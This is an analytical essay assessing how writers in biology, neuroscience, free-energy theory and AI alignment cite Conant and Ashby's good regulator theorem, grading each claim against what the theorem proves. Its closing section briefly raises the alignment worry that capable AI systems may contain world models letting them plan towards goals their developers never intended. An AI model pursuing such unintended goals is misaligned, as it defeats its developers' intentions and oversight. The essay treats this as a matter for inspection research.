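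### Biology papers that cite the 1970 theorem

Some writers on biology cite Conant and Ashby. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* claims that adaptive organisms must have or embody a model of their environment. The theorem doesn't support this claim as worded, because the claim leaves out the condition that the regulator be optimal.

The paper then offers two interpretations, which deserve different grades. The first is instrumental, meaning that a scientist can describe the organism's behaviour with a predictive model. Supporting it requires a different result, most obviously Virgo and colleagues' proof about interpreting regulators. The second is a claim about how the organism works inside, which the paper rightly calls "necessarily subject to empirical scrutiny", so the theorem cannot establish it alone. Researchers have tested this claim for bacterial chemotaxis, and an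 author could cite Yi and colleagues instead of the theorem.

*TEVSER*, which presents a theory of consciousness based on regulation, relies on the theorem much more heavily. It states the theorem as the claim that every good regulator "must contain" a model of its system, and extends this to living things with many regulators. It argues that even the simplest regulator must embody the variable it regulates in some form, and that the full set of these models makes up the organism's "self-representation".

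This is unsupported, as the integral controller shows. After the controller has adapted, y is 3 whatever the disturbance was, so the stored value u carries no information about y, the regulated variable. It reflects the disturbance and the breakdown rate. Collecting the stored values of many such controllers would give a list of disturbances, most of which might come from outside the organism, and it is hard to see why that should count as a representation of the self. The internal model principle would not support the argument either, because its models are also of the disturbances.

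Baltieri and colleagues, who write about control theory as it relates to biology and cognitive science, handle the citation best. They mention the title of the 1970 paper as a slogan and a relative of the law of requisite variety. The good regulator theorem does not establish that a controller contains a model, so they cite the internal model principle for that claim. They also list the assumptions behind the version of the principle they use, including one they find difficult to motivate.

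## Neuroscience: models for movement and attention

In control engineering, an internal model is something that can generate the disturbances a controller has to cancel. Neuroscientists who study movement use the same term for brain networks that act as full working models, simulating the body or an object in the hand. Their evidence comes from experiments on people and does not depend on the 1970 theorem. The theorem matters more in research on attention, where the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues cite it for the principle that a good controller needs a model of what it controls.

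### Forward and inverse models

*From internal models toward metacognitive AI* describes two kinds of model that the brain could use to control movement. A forward model would receive a copy of the command sent to the muscles and predict the resulting feedback from the senses. An inverse model would receive the intended path of the hand and work out the command needed to produce it.

Suppose a command of strength u moves the hand 2u centimetres. For a target 10 centimetres away, the inverse model divides the distance by two and issues a command of strength 5. The forward model multiplies the command by two and predicts a movement of 10 centimetres. If a heavy load then halves the hand's response, the same command moves it only 5 centimetres. The brain could use the difference between the predicted and actual movement to correct both models.

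The function in the 1970 theorem resembles an inverse model, because it maps the situation to an action. The theorem has no counterpart to a forward model, since the regulator never has to predict the effects of its action. A neuroscientist therefore could not use the theorem to show that the brain predicts its own movements, even if the brain met all the theorem's conditions.

### Reaching against a force

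The standard evidence comes from experiments in which a robot disturbs people's reaching movements. In 1994 Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi asked people to hold the handle of a robot arm and reach for targets while the robot pushed on the hand with a force that depended on the hand's velocity. At first the push bent the hand's path, but with practice the path became nearly straight again. When the robot unexpectedly stopped pushing, the path bent the opposite way.

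This after-effect implies that people had learned to produce a force that cancelled the one they expected. Stiffening their arms would also have resisted the push, but a stiff arm would not swing the opposite way once the push was gone. *Separability of Human Motor Memories during reaching adaptation with force cues* gives this kind of anticipation, along with the flexibility of motor commands, as the reason researchers proposed internal models. *The dynamics of motor learning through the formation of internal models* describes a theory by Donchin and colleagues that treats the cancelling force as the output of a learned model of the robot's push. The theory successfully predicted how adaptation would progress over time.

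The after-effect is good evidence for the internal-state reading, because the person still has information about the push after it has stopped. It is weaker evidence for a forward model, because a person could also learn by adjusting commands directly after a bad reach, without predicting anything. *Adaptive Feedback Control in Human Reaching Adaptation to Force Fields* uses the term "forward model" for any mechanism in the nervous system that can predict what an action will lead to, and describes the usual assumption that errors in sensory prediction recalibrate it. *Visuomotor Memory Is Not Bound to Visual Motion* reports a continuing debate over whether adaptation mainly changes a forward model or the controller itself, although the forward model has become a popular answer. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of computational work on movement, describes the internal model as something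 the brain "is hypothesized to construct".

The claim that the brain contains a model of the arm and the forces on it therefore needs support from a result other than the 1970 theorem, and these experiments largely provide it. The theorem would be a poor substitute for them anyway, because people in adaptation experiments are still learning.

### The attention schema theory

Graziano uses "attention" to mean the process by which the brain strengthens some signals and suppresses others, so that the stronger ones have more influence on memory and behaviour. A sudden flash attracts attention automatically, but people can also direct it deliberately. According to the attention schema theory, which dates from 2011, the brain directs attention with the help of a simplified, constantly updated model of its own attention.

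Graziano based the idea on the body schema, the brain's model of the body's shape, position and movement. An attention schema would represent where attention is now and how it is likely to change. When someone looks at an apple, the visual system would represent the apple, and the schema would represent the person's attention to it. Graziano also uses the theory to explain consciousness. He argues that because the schema leaves out neurons and other physical details, people who draw on it come to believe that they have a non-physical inner experience.

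In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) cite ten works on the body schema and motor control to support one half of the analogy, that the brain models the body. They cite the 1970 paper only for a general engineering principle, which they then apply to the other half, attention.

### The principle and its three sources

Wilterson and Graziano state the principle as "any good controller requires a model of the thing it controls". They cite Conant and Ashby's paper, Francis and Wonham's 1976 paper on the internal model principle, and a 2004 textbook on model predictive control by Camacho and Bordons.

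None of these supports the principle as worded. The 1970 theorem is about a regulator's actions, not its contents, and the model in Francis and Wonham's result represents the disturbances rather than the thing under control. In model predictive control, the controller uses a model to compare the likely results of different actions before choosing one. This method works well, which shows that a model can be useful but not that every good controller has one. The putter fixed at 63 degrees is a counterexample to that general claim.

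*A conceptual framework for consciousness* (Graziano, 2022) cites the same three works for a weaker principle, that a controller "benefits from a model of the item it controls". This is true of many controllers but not all, since no model could improve the fixed putter. The 1970 theorem is not evidence for the principle, because Conant and Ashby didn't compare regulators with and without models. Evidence for the principle would have to come from a different result, such as an experiment on the kind of controller in question.

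Graziano's wording becomes stronger later in the paper. He writes that a good control system "needs" a model and, near the end, that good control of attention is "possible only with" one. He also infers from people's skill at directing their attention that the brain "must have an attention schema". This inference depends on the strong version of the principle, so it is unsupported, as is Conant and Ashby's own statement that the brain must model its environment.

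Other papers on the theory make more cautious claims. Webb and Graziano (2015) propose in *The attention schema theory* that a simplified model improves the deliberate control of attention. In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano writes that the brain "may need" such a model to help control attention. Both are testable hypotheses that don't require a theorem about all regulators.

### An agent that catches a ball

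Wilterson and Graziano tested the weaker claim by training a small neural network to play a computer game. In each game, a one-pixel black ball falls through a 10-by-10-pixel grid in ten steps. It moves diagonally for an unpredictable number of steps and then straight down. The network has to catch it with a paddle three pixels wide.

Noise makes the ball hard for the agent to find, because each pixel without the ball has a 50 percent chance of turning black on every step. The only area without noise is a square of three by three pixels called the attention spotlight. The spotlight starts on the ball, and the agent has to keep it there by moving it one pixel at a time. A second grid of the same size, which Wilterson and Graziano call the attention schema, shows only the spotlight's current position.

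The agent gained half a point for each step with the ball in the spotlight and lost half a point for each step without it, so the best possible tracking score was 5. It gained two points for a catch and lost two for a miss. The network had three layers of 200 units and a memory of all its observations in the current game. It started with random settings and learned by trial and error over 150,000 games. Wilterson and Graziano repeated the procedure five times and found little variation.

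With the schema, the agent scored about 3.5 for tracking, which means it kept the ball in the spotlight for about 8.5 of the ten steps. Its catch score was about 0.8, which means it caught about 70 percent of the balls. When Wilterson and Graziano blanked out the schema after training, both scores fell sharply. The agent had therefore come to rely on the schema, but it might have been able to learn to play without one.

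The main experiment therefore trained agents without the schema from the start. They reached a tracking score of only about 0.4, or 5.4 steps out of ten. The information they needed was still available in principle, because the spotlight is visible as a clean patch in a noisy picture. Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that a larger network, or one with more training, might have learned to use it, and say that their result does not extend to all agents.

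In *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, Graziano drops this caution and writes that this experiment and an earlier one, from 2017, "confirm the basic, control-theory principle" that a good control system needs a model. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) better describes the result as computational support for the theory's claim that a model of attention gives an advantage in controlling it. The experiment shows that a model helped this learner on this task within 150,000 games, but it can't show that every regulator needs one, since that claim covers every possible network and task.

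The second grid may also not be a "model". It gives the agent an exact reading of the spotlight's position, so an engineer would probably call it a sensor. The 1970 theorem assumes that the regulator sees the system's state. The agent with the second grid comes closer to meeting that condition, so the experiment is better evidence that seeing the state clearly helps than it is for the theorem's conclusion. Wilterson and Graziano argue that the agent also learned a predictive model, stored implicitly in its network's connections, but their scores do not measure this separately.

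### An agent that makes its own schema

In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) asked whether an agent would develop an attention schema without one built in. They describe Graziano's theory as inspired partly by model-based control theory, for which they cite the 1970 paper. The citation is harmless because it concerns where the idea came from, not whether it is true.

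Their game was similar, but the black square in the second grid no longer followed the spotlight. The agent could move the square freely, and the square's position did not affect the rewards. The table shows the results with the original level of noise. The last column converts the catch score into a percentage.

| The square in the second grid | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Catch score (maximum 2) | Balls caught |
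|---|---|---|---|
| Under the agent's control | 3.74 | 1.73 | 93% |
| Always copies the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 | 94% |
| Moves at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 | 49% |
| Missing after training | −0.82 | −0.89 | 28% |
| Missing during training and testing | −0.39 | −0.84 | 29% |

The agent learned to move the square in a way that carried information about the spotlight, and it did as well as an agent with an exact copy. The square did not follow the spotlight precisely, but it only had to add some information that the noisy picture lacked. A separate network identified the spotlight's position among 64 possibilities 60 percent of the time from the picture alone, and 81 percent of the time from the picture and the square together.

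The schema emerged through learning, which strengthens the theory, but its value depended on the task. Piefke and colleagues trained separate agents at other noise levels and found that the schema helped most at intermediate levels. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the spotlight's position was obvious, and moving the square at random did little harm. That agent controlled its attention well without depending on a schema, an exception that the universal claim does not allow.

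The square still carried information about the spotlight in that agent, so finding such information in a network or a brain is not enough to show that the system needs it.

The agent's lack of memory may explain part of the schema's benefit. Piefke and colleagues removed the 2021 agent's memory, so the square's position was one of the few ways to carry information from one step to the next. They suggest that memory or a larger network might make a schema less useful, but did not test either.

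### Schemas in larger networks

Other researchers have added attention schemas to networks that use the attention mechanism of transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. This mechanism calculates how much weight to give each part of the input. That is very different from moving a spotlight across a grid, so these studies test a broader version of the idea.

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, justify the approach with the claim that "a good controller contains a model of the item being controlled", citing only Conant and Ashby. The theorem does not support this claim, because the claim replaces "be" with "contain" and omits the theorem's conditions. They compared five ways of combining attention with a second network, in games where several agents had to avoid ghosts or clean a maze together. In the version based on Graziano's theory, the second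 network predicted the result of attention and could also switch parts of it off. This version did best, but they call the results preliminary and at one point describe its advantages as "marginal".

Graziano's own group later trained networks to classify pictures, and trained some of them to predict their own attention as well (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024, *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*). Networks with this extra training were better at telling another network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones. Their own patterns were also easier for other networks to recognise, and pairs of them did better at painting a scene together. They improved only on tasks that involved another agent's attention, so the study supports the theory's social claims more than its claim about control.

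Farrell and colleagues also discuss a possible explanation that has little to do with control. Premakumar and colleagues found that networks trained to predict their own internal activity became simpler and more regular, apparently because simple activity is easier to predict. A schema might likewise improve a network by simplifying it during training, even if the network never uses the schema to direct its attention.

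*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, by Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), raises a similar question. They added a module that compresses a transformer's attention scores into a limited set of learned codes, reconstructs the scores from the codes and adds the result to the originals. They report more accurate image classification, faster learning and better performance on noisy data, but they attribute the better performance on noisy data to the compression itself. Compression can filter out noise whether or not one thinks of the codes as a model of attention, so this gain is weak evidence for Graziano's principle.

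### Evidence from people

Experiments on people are needed to determine whether the human brain has an attention schema. Graziano's best evidence is that a stimulus can attract people's attention without their being aware of it, but they then have trouble controlling that attention. They cannot keep their attention on the stimulus when the task requires it, or suppress their attention when the stimulus is a distraction. The theory predicts this, since a failure of the schema should disrupt both awareness and control.

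Experimenters often make a stimulus invisible by weakening it, and the weaker signal alone could impair control of attention. In *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reviewed experiments designed to limit this problem and found that awareness was linked more clearly to the control of attention than to anything else they considered. They caution that the link does not establish a common mechanism. A stronger internal signal might both make a person aware of a stimulus and improve control of attention, without a model of attention causing either.

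## The free-energy principle

The free-energy principle is far more general than Graziano's theory, which gives the brain a model only for controlling attention. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the principle as a theory of the brain and later extended it to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings, from single cells to social networks. Its central claim is that such a thing looks as if it infers the causes of its sensations and acts on those inferences.

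Writers on the principle often mention the 1970 theorem alongside this claim. Some treat the theorem as an ancestor of the principle, a historical claim that doesn't depend on what Conant and Ashby proved. Others treat it as independent support or as a premise, so their arguments depend on the details of the proof.

### Surprise and free energy

Living things keep to a small range of states. A fish spends nearly all its life in water, so it is unlikely to be found on land. In information theory, the surprise of an observation o is −log₂ p(o), where p(o) is its probability. Surprise is zero for an observation that is certain to occur and grows as the observation becomes less likely. If a system's statistics stay the same, its average surprise over a long time equals the entropy of its observations. An organism that avoids surprising observations therefore keeps their entropy low, which sounds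 much like Conant and Ashby's measure of good regulation.

But an organism can't easily work out how surprising an observation is, because it would have to add up the probability of that observation under every possible cause. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, explain how variational free energy gets round this problem. It is a number that is never smaller than the surprise, and it has two ingredients. The generative model, p(o, s), gives the probability of each combination of an observation o and a hidden cause s. The recognition density, q(s), is the current guess about the cause. The formula is

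F = Σ q(s) log₂ [q(s) / p(o, s)] = −log₂ p(o) + D,

where the sum runs over all possible causes. D measures how far the guess is from the best one the model allows, p(s|o), and it is zero only when the two are the same. Friston's group uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

Suppose a cow's skin turns cold. In the cow's generative model, the wind blows 20 percent of the time, and the skin is cold 90 percent of the time in wind and 15 percent of the time otherwise. The probability of cold skin is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3, and its surprise is 1.74 bits. If the cow still guesses a 20 percent chance of wind, the free energy is 2.22 bits. The best guess is 0.18/0.3, or 60 percent, which lowers the free energy to 1.74 bits.

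Action can lower it further, but a better guess cannot. If the cow walks behind a hedge and its skin warms up, the surprise of the new observation is only 0.51 bits. Friston calls perceiving and acting in this way active inference.

### The argument from Markov blankets

Friston wrote in 2010 that a self-organising system at equilibrium with its environment "must minimize its free energy" (quoted in *The Problem of Meaning*, 2022). The argument then was that a system that failed to do so could not last. In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston conceded that this was somewhat tautological and reversed it, arguing that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy.

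The new argument starts from a boundary called a Markov blanket. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* defines it by the condition

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b),

where η is the external state, μ the internal state and b the state of the blanket. Once one knows b, the inside gives no further information about the outside. The blanket has two parts. Sensory states carry influence inwards and active states carry it outwards. For a cell, the blanket could be the membrane and the filaments that move it. By Friston's account a candle flame has no blanket, because the flow of gas destroys any arrangement of molecules at its surface almost at once.

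Friston also assumes that the system is ergodic, meaning that the share of time it spends in a state over a long period equals the probability of finding it there. On average, such a system moves towards its more probable states, though it may take an indirect route. The internal and active states are part of this movement. They have no direct access to the external states, but the direction in which they move depends on them. Friston writes that both kinds of state behave "as if they know where they are" among the external states.

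Friston then lets each internal state stand for a guess q about the external states. He states in a lemma that internal and active states move so as to reduce the free energy of that guess, and concludes that the internal states "will appear to" engage in Bayesian inference. This conclusion describes how the system moves and leaves open whether anything inside it performs a calculation.

The argument applies to many things that nobody would call alive. *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) responds by distinguishing mere active inference from adaptive active inference, and treats only systems with the adaptive kind as autonomous. Even proponents of the principle therefore need a criterion beyond having a Markov blanket to identify organisms.

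### The dark room

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith recently repeated the objection that organisms that avoid surprise might be expected to find a dark room and stay there. A review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers that surprise is always relative to a particular model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) gives the same answer in symbols, as the difference between entropy, H[S], and entropy given a model, H[S|m].

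Suppose an animal's model gives it a 90 percent chance of finding food each day. If it lives outdoors and finds food at that rate, its average surprise is 0.47 bits a day. In the dark room it never finds food. An onlooker could predict its days perfectly, so their entropy is zero, but under the animal's model each day has a surprise of 3.32 bits.

This reply works for the animal in the example, but it requires the generative model to include what the animal needs as well as how its surroundings behave. Ramstead and colleagues accept this and call generative models normative, since they describe what ought to be the case for a creature of that kind. The reply also fits awkwardly with the 2013 argument, in which the probabilities come from the system's own long-run behaviour. By that standard, an animal that had always lived in the dark room would find nothing surprising there. Friston could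 answer that the animal would soon starve and so would have no long-run behaviour.

Conant and Ashby's measure does not depend on which outcomes are expected, so it gives the same score to a hunter who always misses and one who always hits. Low outcome entropy is therefore a different standard from low surprise, and a regulator can meet one without meeting the other.

### A map from the inside to the outside

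Later versions of the principle relate a system's internal states to its external states through averages. In 2021 Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues, including Friston, asked when a function maps the average internal state for each blanket state to the average external state for the same blanket state. This function is usually called the synchronisation map.

Even a stone can have a map from its average internal state to the average state of its surroundings, as a linear example shows. Let b be the difference between the stone's surface temperature and its usual value. Suppose that for each b, the air outside averages 0.8b above its own usual temperature and the stone's core averages 0.4b above its own. When the surface is 5 degrees warmer than usual, the air averages 4 degrees above normal and the core averages 2. The map from the core's average to the air's is multiplication by 2, for every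 b.

The same map would exist for any internal variable whose average is 0.4b, whether or not the system uses that variable. If the amounts of two chemicals in a cell both had this average, and one chemical steered the cell's movement while the other did nothing, the map would be identical for both.

The map does not always exist. If the internal average were b² instead of 0.4b, surface readings of 1 and −1 would both give an internal average of 1, but the external averages would be 0.8 and −0.8, so no function could map the internal average to the external one.

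The theorem's function h is a different kind of object, as the table shows.

| | Function h in the 1970 theorem | Synchronisation map |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | The system's actual state | The average internal state for a given blanket state |
| Leads to | The regulator's action | The average external state for the same blanket state |
| Exists when | Outcome entropy is lowest and there is no needless randomness | Equal averages inside always go with equal averages outside |
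| If the regulator's side never varies | h is constant, like the fixed putter's angle | There is no map, unless the average outside is constant too |

So h describes what a successful regulator does, while the synchronisation map describes a correlation across a boundary. A proof that one of them exists has no bearing on the other. The map gives more information than h about the inside of a system, but only on average. On a particular day the core of the stone might be 3 degrees above normal when the surface is at 5, and doubling the core's figure would give 6 degrees for the air instead of 4.

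### Ancestor, support or premise

The strongest historical case comes from *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (Seth, 2015), in which the neuroscientist Anil Seth examines the origins of predictive processing, the theory that brains work by predicting their sensory input and correcting the errors. Most accounts begin with Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physiologist who described perception as inference. Seth proposes Ashby's cybernetics as another "starting point", because Ashby treated perception and action as ways to keep vital quantities such as blood sugar within limits. This historical claim can be right even if the theorem proves less than its title suggests. Ashby's influence on Friston is easy to document, since *A Free Energy Principle for Biological Systems* (Friston, 2012) cites both the 1970 paper and a 1947 paper by Ashby on self-organisation.

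*Life as we know it* mentions the theorem only after the free-energy lemma, so the lemma doesn't rest on it. Friston writes that the result is "exactly consistent with the good regulator theorem", which he summarises as "every good regulator is a model of its environment". *Knowing one's place* (2015) similarly describes internal states and action as minimising free energy in a way that is "consistent with" the theorem.

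Consistency is easy to achieve and provides almost no support here, because the two results mainly share the word "model". The 1970 proof lets the regulator's action depend directly on the system's state. Behind a Markov blanket, the internal and active states have no direct access to the external state, so the theorem doesn't cover most of the systems that Friston describes. The exception is a system whose sensory states determine the external state, and only the repaired version of the theorem covers that case. The entropy conditions also differ, since Friston's argument puts an upper limit on the entropy of the organism's own states, whereas the theorem requires the entropy of outcomes to be as low as possible.

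Friston's gloss omits "simplest" and replaces "system" with "environment". The replacement is harmless if the environment is the system under control. The gloss then matches the theorem under the paper's weak definition of a model, except that it leaves out a condition. But Friston uses "model" to mean a set of beliefs encoded by internal states, and he needs a different result to show that a regulator has one. His own lemma would be enough if it were true. He could instead cite Virgo and colleagues' proof about interpreting regulators.

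A few authors rely on the theorem more directly. Ramstead and colleagues first call active inference "a new take on" it, which claims only that the idea descends from the theorem. They then restate the theorem to say that one system can control another "if and only if" the first is isomorphic to the second in the relevant respect, or is "a statistical model of the relevant properties of that system", and they derive a point about control from this restatement. Neither direction of the "if and only if" is supported, since the controller that reversed every correction had a model but no control, and the fixed putter achieves control without one.

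The papers also differ on what is being modelled. In Friston's reading it is the environment, but Ramstead and colleagues write that generative models "model the acting organism", and they treat the organism and its behaviour as what is controlled. The theorem does not support claims about a regulator's model of itself.

Seth uses the theorem as a premise when he sums up the purpose of cognition. He argues that a control mechanism has to cope with many disturbances and that, by the theorem, it "must instantiate a model of the system to be controlled", where the system includes the body and its environment. He is more careful elsewhere in the same work, where he describes Conant and Ashby as attempting to show their claim formally and says that a controller can satisfy the theorem with only an implicit model.

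Seth's example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls rise and partly close the steam valve. He suggests that the height of the balls is an implicit model because it corresponds to conditions that affect the engine. The height does carry information about the load, since a heavier load needs more steam and the balls must settle lower to let it through. But like a thermostat, the governor senses only the outcome, in this case the engine's speed, and it lets that speed drop slightly under a heavy load. The theorem therefore doesn't cover it, and an engineer learns about its implicit model from the mechanics of the valve instead.

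Seth thinks explicit inference becomes worthwhile when one sensation can have many causes and one cause can produce many sensations. This is a better reason than the theorem to expect brains to contain models. The theorem has no bearing on Seth's argument because Conant and Ashby's regulator never has to work out what state the system is in.

In February 2026 Ruffini wrote that the regulator theorem "underpins" the free-energy principle and "is only proven in limited settings". If "underpins" means that the principle follows from the theorem, the claim is unsupported, because Friston's argument starts from ergodicity and Markov blankets and does not depend on the 1970 paper. The claim is reasonable as a description of what inspired people.

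| Source | Use of the theorem | Role | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth | Cybernetics as a "starting point" | Ancestor | Reasonable history, with nothing in the proof to grade |
| Friston (2013) | "Exactly consistent with" the theorem | Support | Needs a different result |
| *Knowing one's place* | "Consistent with" the theorem | Support | Needs a different result |
| Ramstead and colleagues | Control "if and only if" there is a model | Premise | Unsupported |
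| Seth | A controller "must instantiate a model" | Premise | Unsupported as worded |
| Ruffini | The theorem "underpins" the principle | Premise | Unsupported, unless it means inspiration |

### Seth on regulating the body

Predictive processing began as a theory of sight and the other outward senses. Seth argues that it may apply more naturally to interoception, the perception of the body from within, because an unexpected level of oxygen in the blood is usually a bad sign, while unexpected sights are often harmless. He thinks the brain predicts the body's state mainly to control it, and that perception of the outside world serves the same purpose.

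Seth's version brings the theory closer to Conant and Ashby's example of the cow, whose brain mostly regulates its own body. It avoids the unexplained step from body to environment in their 1970 paper's remarks about the brain.

The brain still has only indirect access to the body. Nautilus' *We Are Beast Machines* explains that interoceptive signals carry information about things like heartbeats, blood pressure and stomach tension, and reflect how well the body is being regulated. In the theorem's terms, much of this is information about outcomes. A brain that corrected blood pressure only after sensing a change would be responding to errors, like a thermostat, and would not need to guess the cause.

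In 2018, Seth and Manos Tsakiris developed the idea into an account of bodily selfhood, the basic experience of being a body. They proposed that this experience comes from predictions that serve to regulate the body, not to find out where its organs are or what shape they have. This would explain why people don't usually experience their bodies from within as objects. *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026) calls their proposal a leading account from the perspective of active inference.

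The theorem can't establish the first step of such an account, from regulating the body to having predictions about it. That step needs other evidence, such as experiments in which the body prepares for a change before any error has occurred. The theorem also can't establish the last step, from predictions to experience. *From Maps to Metabolism* rightly says that the theorem leaves open what kind of physical organisation a model would need to ground experience.

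### Being a model or having one

Writers on the principle disagree about whether an organism is a model of its world or has one. In *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, Bruineberg distinguishes three interpretations. The Helmholtzian interpretation treats the brain as something like a scientist who infers hidden causes. Its defenders include Jakob Hohwy. The cybernetic interpretation is Seth's. The enactive interpretation, which Bruineberg helped to develop, gives priority to the organism's skilled dealings with its surroundings.

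The literature uses both verbs and several others. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* (2016) describes the nervous system as "constituting" part of a generative model. *Answering Schrödinger's question* (2018) holds that internal states must encode a probability distribution. *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (2020) says that anything with a Markov blanket "can be cast as" performing a simple form of inference and possessing an implicit generative model.

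Ramstead and colleagues try to settle the matter by using a different verb for each of the theory's two probability distributions. The organism embodies the recognition density, because its internal states encode the current guess. It enacts the generative model, which no brain state encodes and which exists only in the way the organism's behaviour keeps bringing about the conditions it expects. For example, a cow that always walks to shelter when it is cold behaves in accordance with a model in which cows are warm, even if its neurons don't encode that model.

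Their opponents think that a generative model is a structure in the brain that works like a map. Ramstead and colleagues list four requirements for such a structure: it must resemble what it represents, the organism must be able to exploit the resemblance, it must be usable offline, and it must allow the organism to detect errors. These requirements are a useful test for the whole literature. The stone's core meets the first, since its average temperature tracks that of the air, but fails the other three. Proving that a synchronisation map exists therefore falls well short of showing that an organism has a map of its world.

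Ramstead and colleagues' claim that organisms enact a generative model needs a different result from Conant and Ashby's theorem. The theorem is about behaviour, and the word "be" in Conant and Ashby's title seems to favour the enactive side, but h only specifies which action goes with which state. An organism could follow h without expecting anything, whereas Ramstead and colleagues' generative model includes preferences and expectations about the results of action.

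Friston now seems content to leave the dispute open. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, he responds to the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, who argues that the brain performs inference only in an idealised description. Friston answers "yes and no", taking "as if" to mean "a mathematical equivalence that lends itself to multiple interpretations". If he is right, the mathematics can't show which interpretation is true of a brain, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere, as it did for reaching movements.

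### Technical criticisms

In 2021 Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai published a detailed check of the argument in *Life as we know it* and related papers. They found that the papers' definitions of Markov blankets were not equivalent, and that some steps in rewriting the equations of motion required unstated assumptions. They also gave counterexamples to the free-energy lemma as Friston had worded it, and concluded that he had not sufficiently justified the interpretation as Bayesian inference.

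The 2013 proof has a weak point. Friston shows that the slope of D, the gap between the guess and the best guess, has to be zero, and infers that D must be at its minimum and the two guesses equal. But D can have a slope of zero without being zero. In the cow example, D was 0.48 bits before the cow changed its guess. If D were 0.48 bits for every internal state, its slope would be zero everywhere and the guess would always be wrong.

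Friston, Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied the same year. They treated the criticisms as observations about an early formulation, and discussed how circular flows couple the different sets of states and how exact inference differs from approximate inference. The reply helps the later theory more than the earlier lemma. Biehl and his co-authors had already pointed out that newer versions attach the guess to different variables, which substantially changes the theory's meaning. When a paper cites the 2013 lemma as proof that organisms model their world, it therefore matters which version its argument needs.

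In 2022, Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley tested a newer version of the principle on the simplest systems they could, with linear equations and weak connections between parts. They found that the required blankets and restrictions on circular flow occurred together only in a narrow range of cases, which lacked the asymmetry between perception and action expected of a living thing.

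Their more serious objection was that the argument confuses the change in an average with the average change. Suppose again that the inside averages 0.4b. Over a long period, it will average 0.8 when b is 2. But if b has just jumped from 1 to 2 and the inside responds slowly, the inside will still be near 0.4, and doubling that gives 0.8 for the outside instead of 1.6. The long-run averages ignore the system's recent history, whereas an organism that tracked its surroundings would do so from moment to moment.

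Conor Heins and Da Costa responded to the point about blankets. For systems whose long-run statistics follow a bell curve, they derived exactly when a lack of direct connections between inside and outside produces a Markov blanket. They thereby replaced a sweeping claim with a checkable condition and conceded that a boundary doesn't guarantee a blanket. They didn't answer the objection about averages. Friston and colleagues have since restated the principle in terms of whole paths through time, which makes it depend less on long-run averages but also makes it a different argument from the one most earlier papers cite.

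### Two kinds of Markov blanket

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Jelle Bruineberg, Krzysztof Dołęga, Joe Dewhurst and Manuel Baltieri, raised a philosophical objection that would stand even if the mathematics were correct. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for statisticians. In a diagram of which variables depend on which, a variable's blanket is the set of other variables needed to predict it. Once those are known, the rest add nothing to the prediction. Bruineberg and his co-authors call this a "Pearl blanket". They use "Friston blanket" for a real boundary between an organism and the world, and argue that writers on the free-energy principle often conflate the two.

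The difference matters because a Pearl blanket is part of a diagram. If a scientist models the cow with one variable for its skin, the skin may be the blanket. Adding a variable for the warm air trapped in its coat may move the blanket outwards, although the cow hasn't changed. The same objection applies to models. The fact that a scientist can make inferences about a cow with a model doesn't show that the cow is making inferences within a model of its own. Bruineberg and his co-authors allow that someone could defend the stronger claim, but only with further philosophical premises that the success of the mathematics doesn't supply.

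Maxwell Ramstead questioned both distinctions in a commentary, drawing on instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are tools for prediction and need not mirror reality. The earlier *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* had already accepted that the boundaries of a blanket are relative and variable, and that an organism consists of blankets within blankets. A cell, an organ and a whole animal can each have a blanket, depending on what the scientist wants to explain.

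This is a good defence of the principle as a modelling tool, but it is much less help in showing that brains contain models, because an instrumentalist treats the blanket and the beliefs behind it as parts of the scientist's description. On that view, the principle supports at most the claim that an organism behaves as if it had a model. Anyone who claims that a particular organism actually has one must look inside it.

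## AI alignment: from competence to world models

AI systems are easier to inspect than animals because researchers can read and change every number in them. But some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, have hoped to learn about capable systems without inspecting them. They argue from the good regulator theorem that any capable system must contain a world model. If they are right, people may be able to find out what information a system contains, including information that does not appear in its answers. The world model could also let the system plan towards goals that nobody wanted it to have.

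### The argument step by step

Thobani writes that people sometimes cite the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle as mathematical proofs that an agent needs an internal model of the world to act optimally. In AI alignment, the full argument is:

1. A capable AI system regulates its environment.
2. A good regulator is a model of what it regulates.
3. So the system contains a model of its environment.
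4. So people can find and read what the system knows, or the system plans towards goals.

The theorem counts a regulator as better when its outcomes have lower entropy, so a less capable regulator can rank higher. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gave the example of streets that tend to fill with rubbish. Suppose that on one day in five the wind makes them dirty whatever a cleaning robot does, and that on other days they are clean only if the robot cleans them. A robot that cleans whenever it can leaves the streets clean four days in five, which gives an outcome entropy of 0.72 bits. A robot that never moves leaves them dirty every day, which gives an entropy of zero and makes it the better regulator by the theorem's measure. Wentworth's repaired version avoids this problem because it uses expected utility, which is closer to what people mean by capability.

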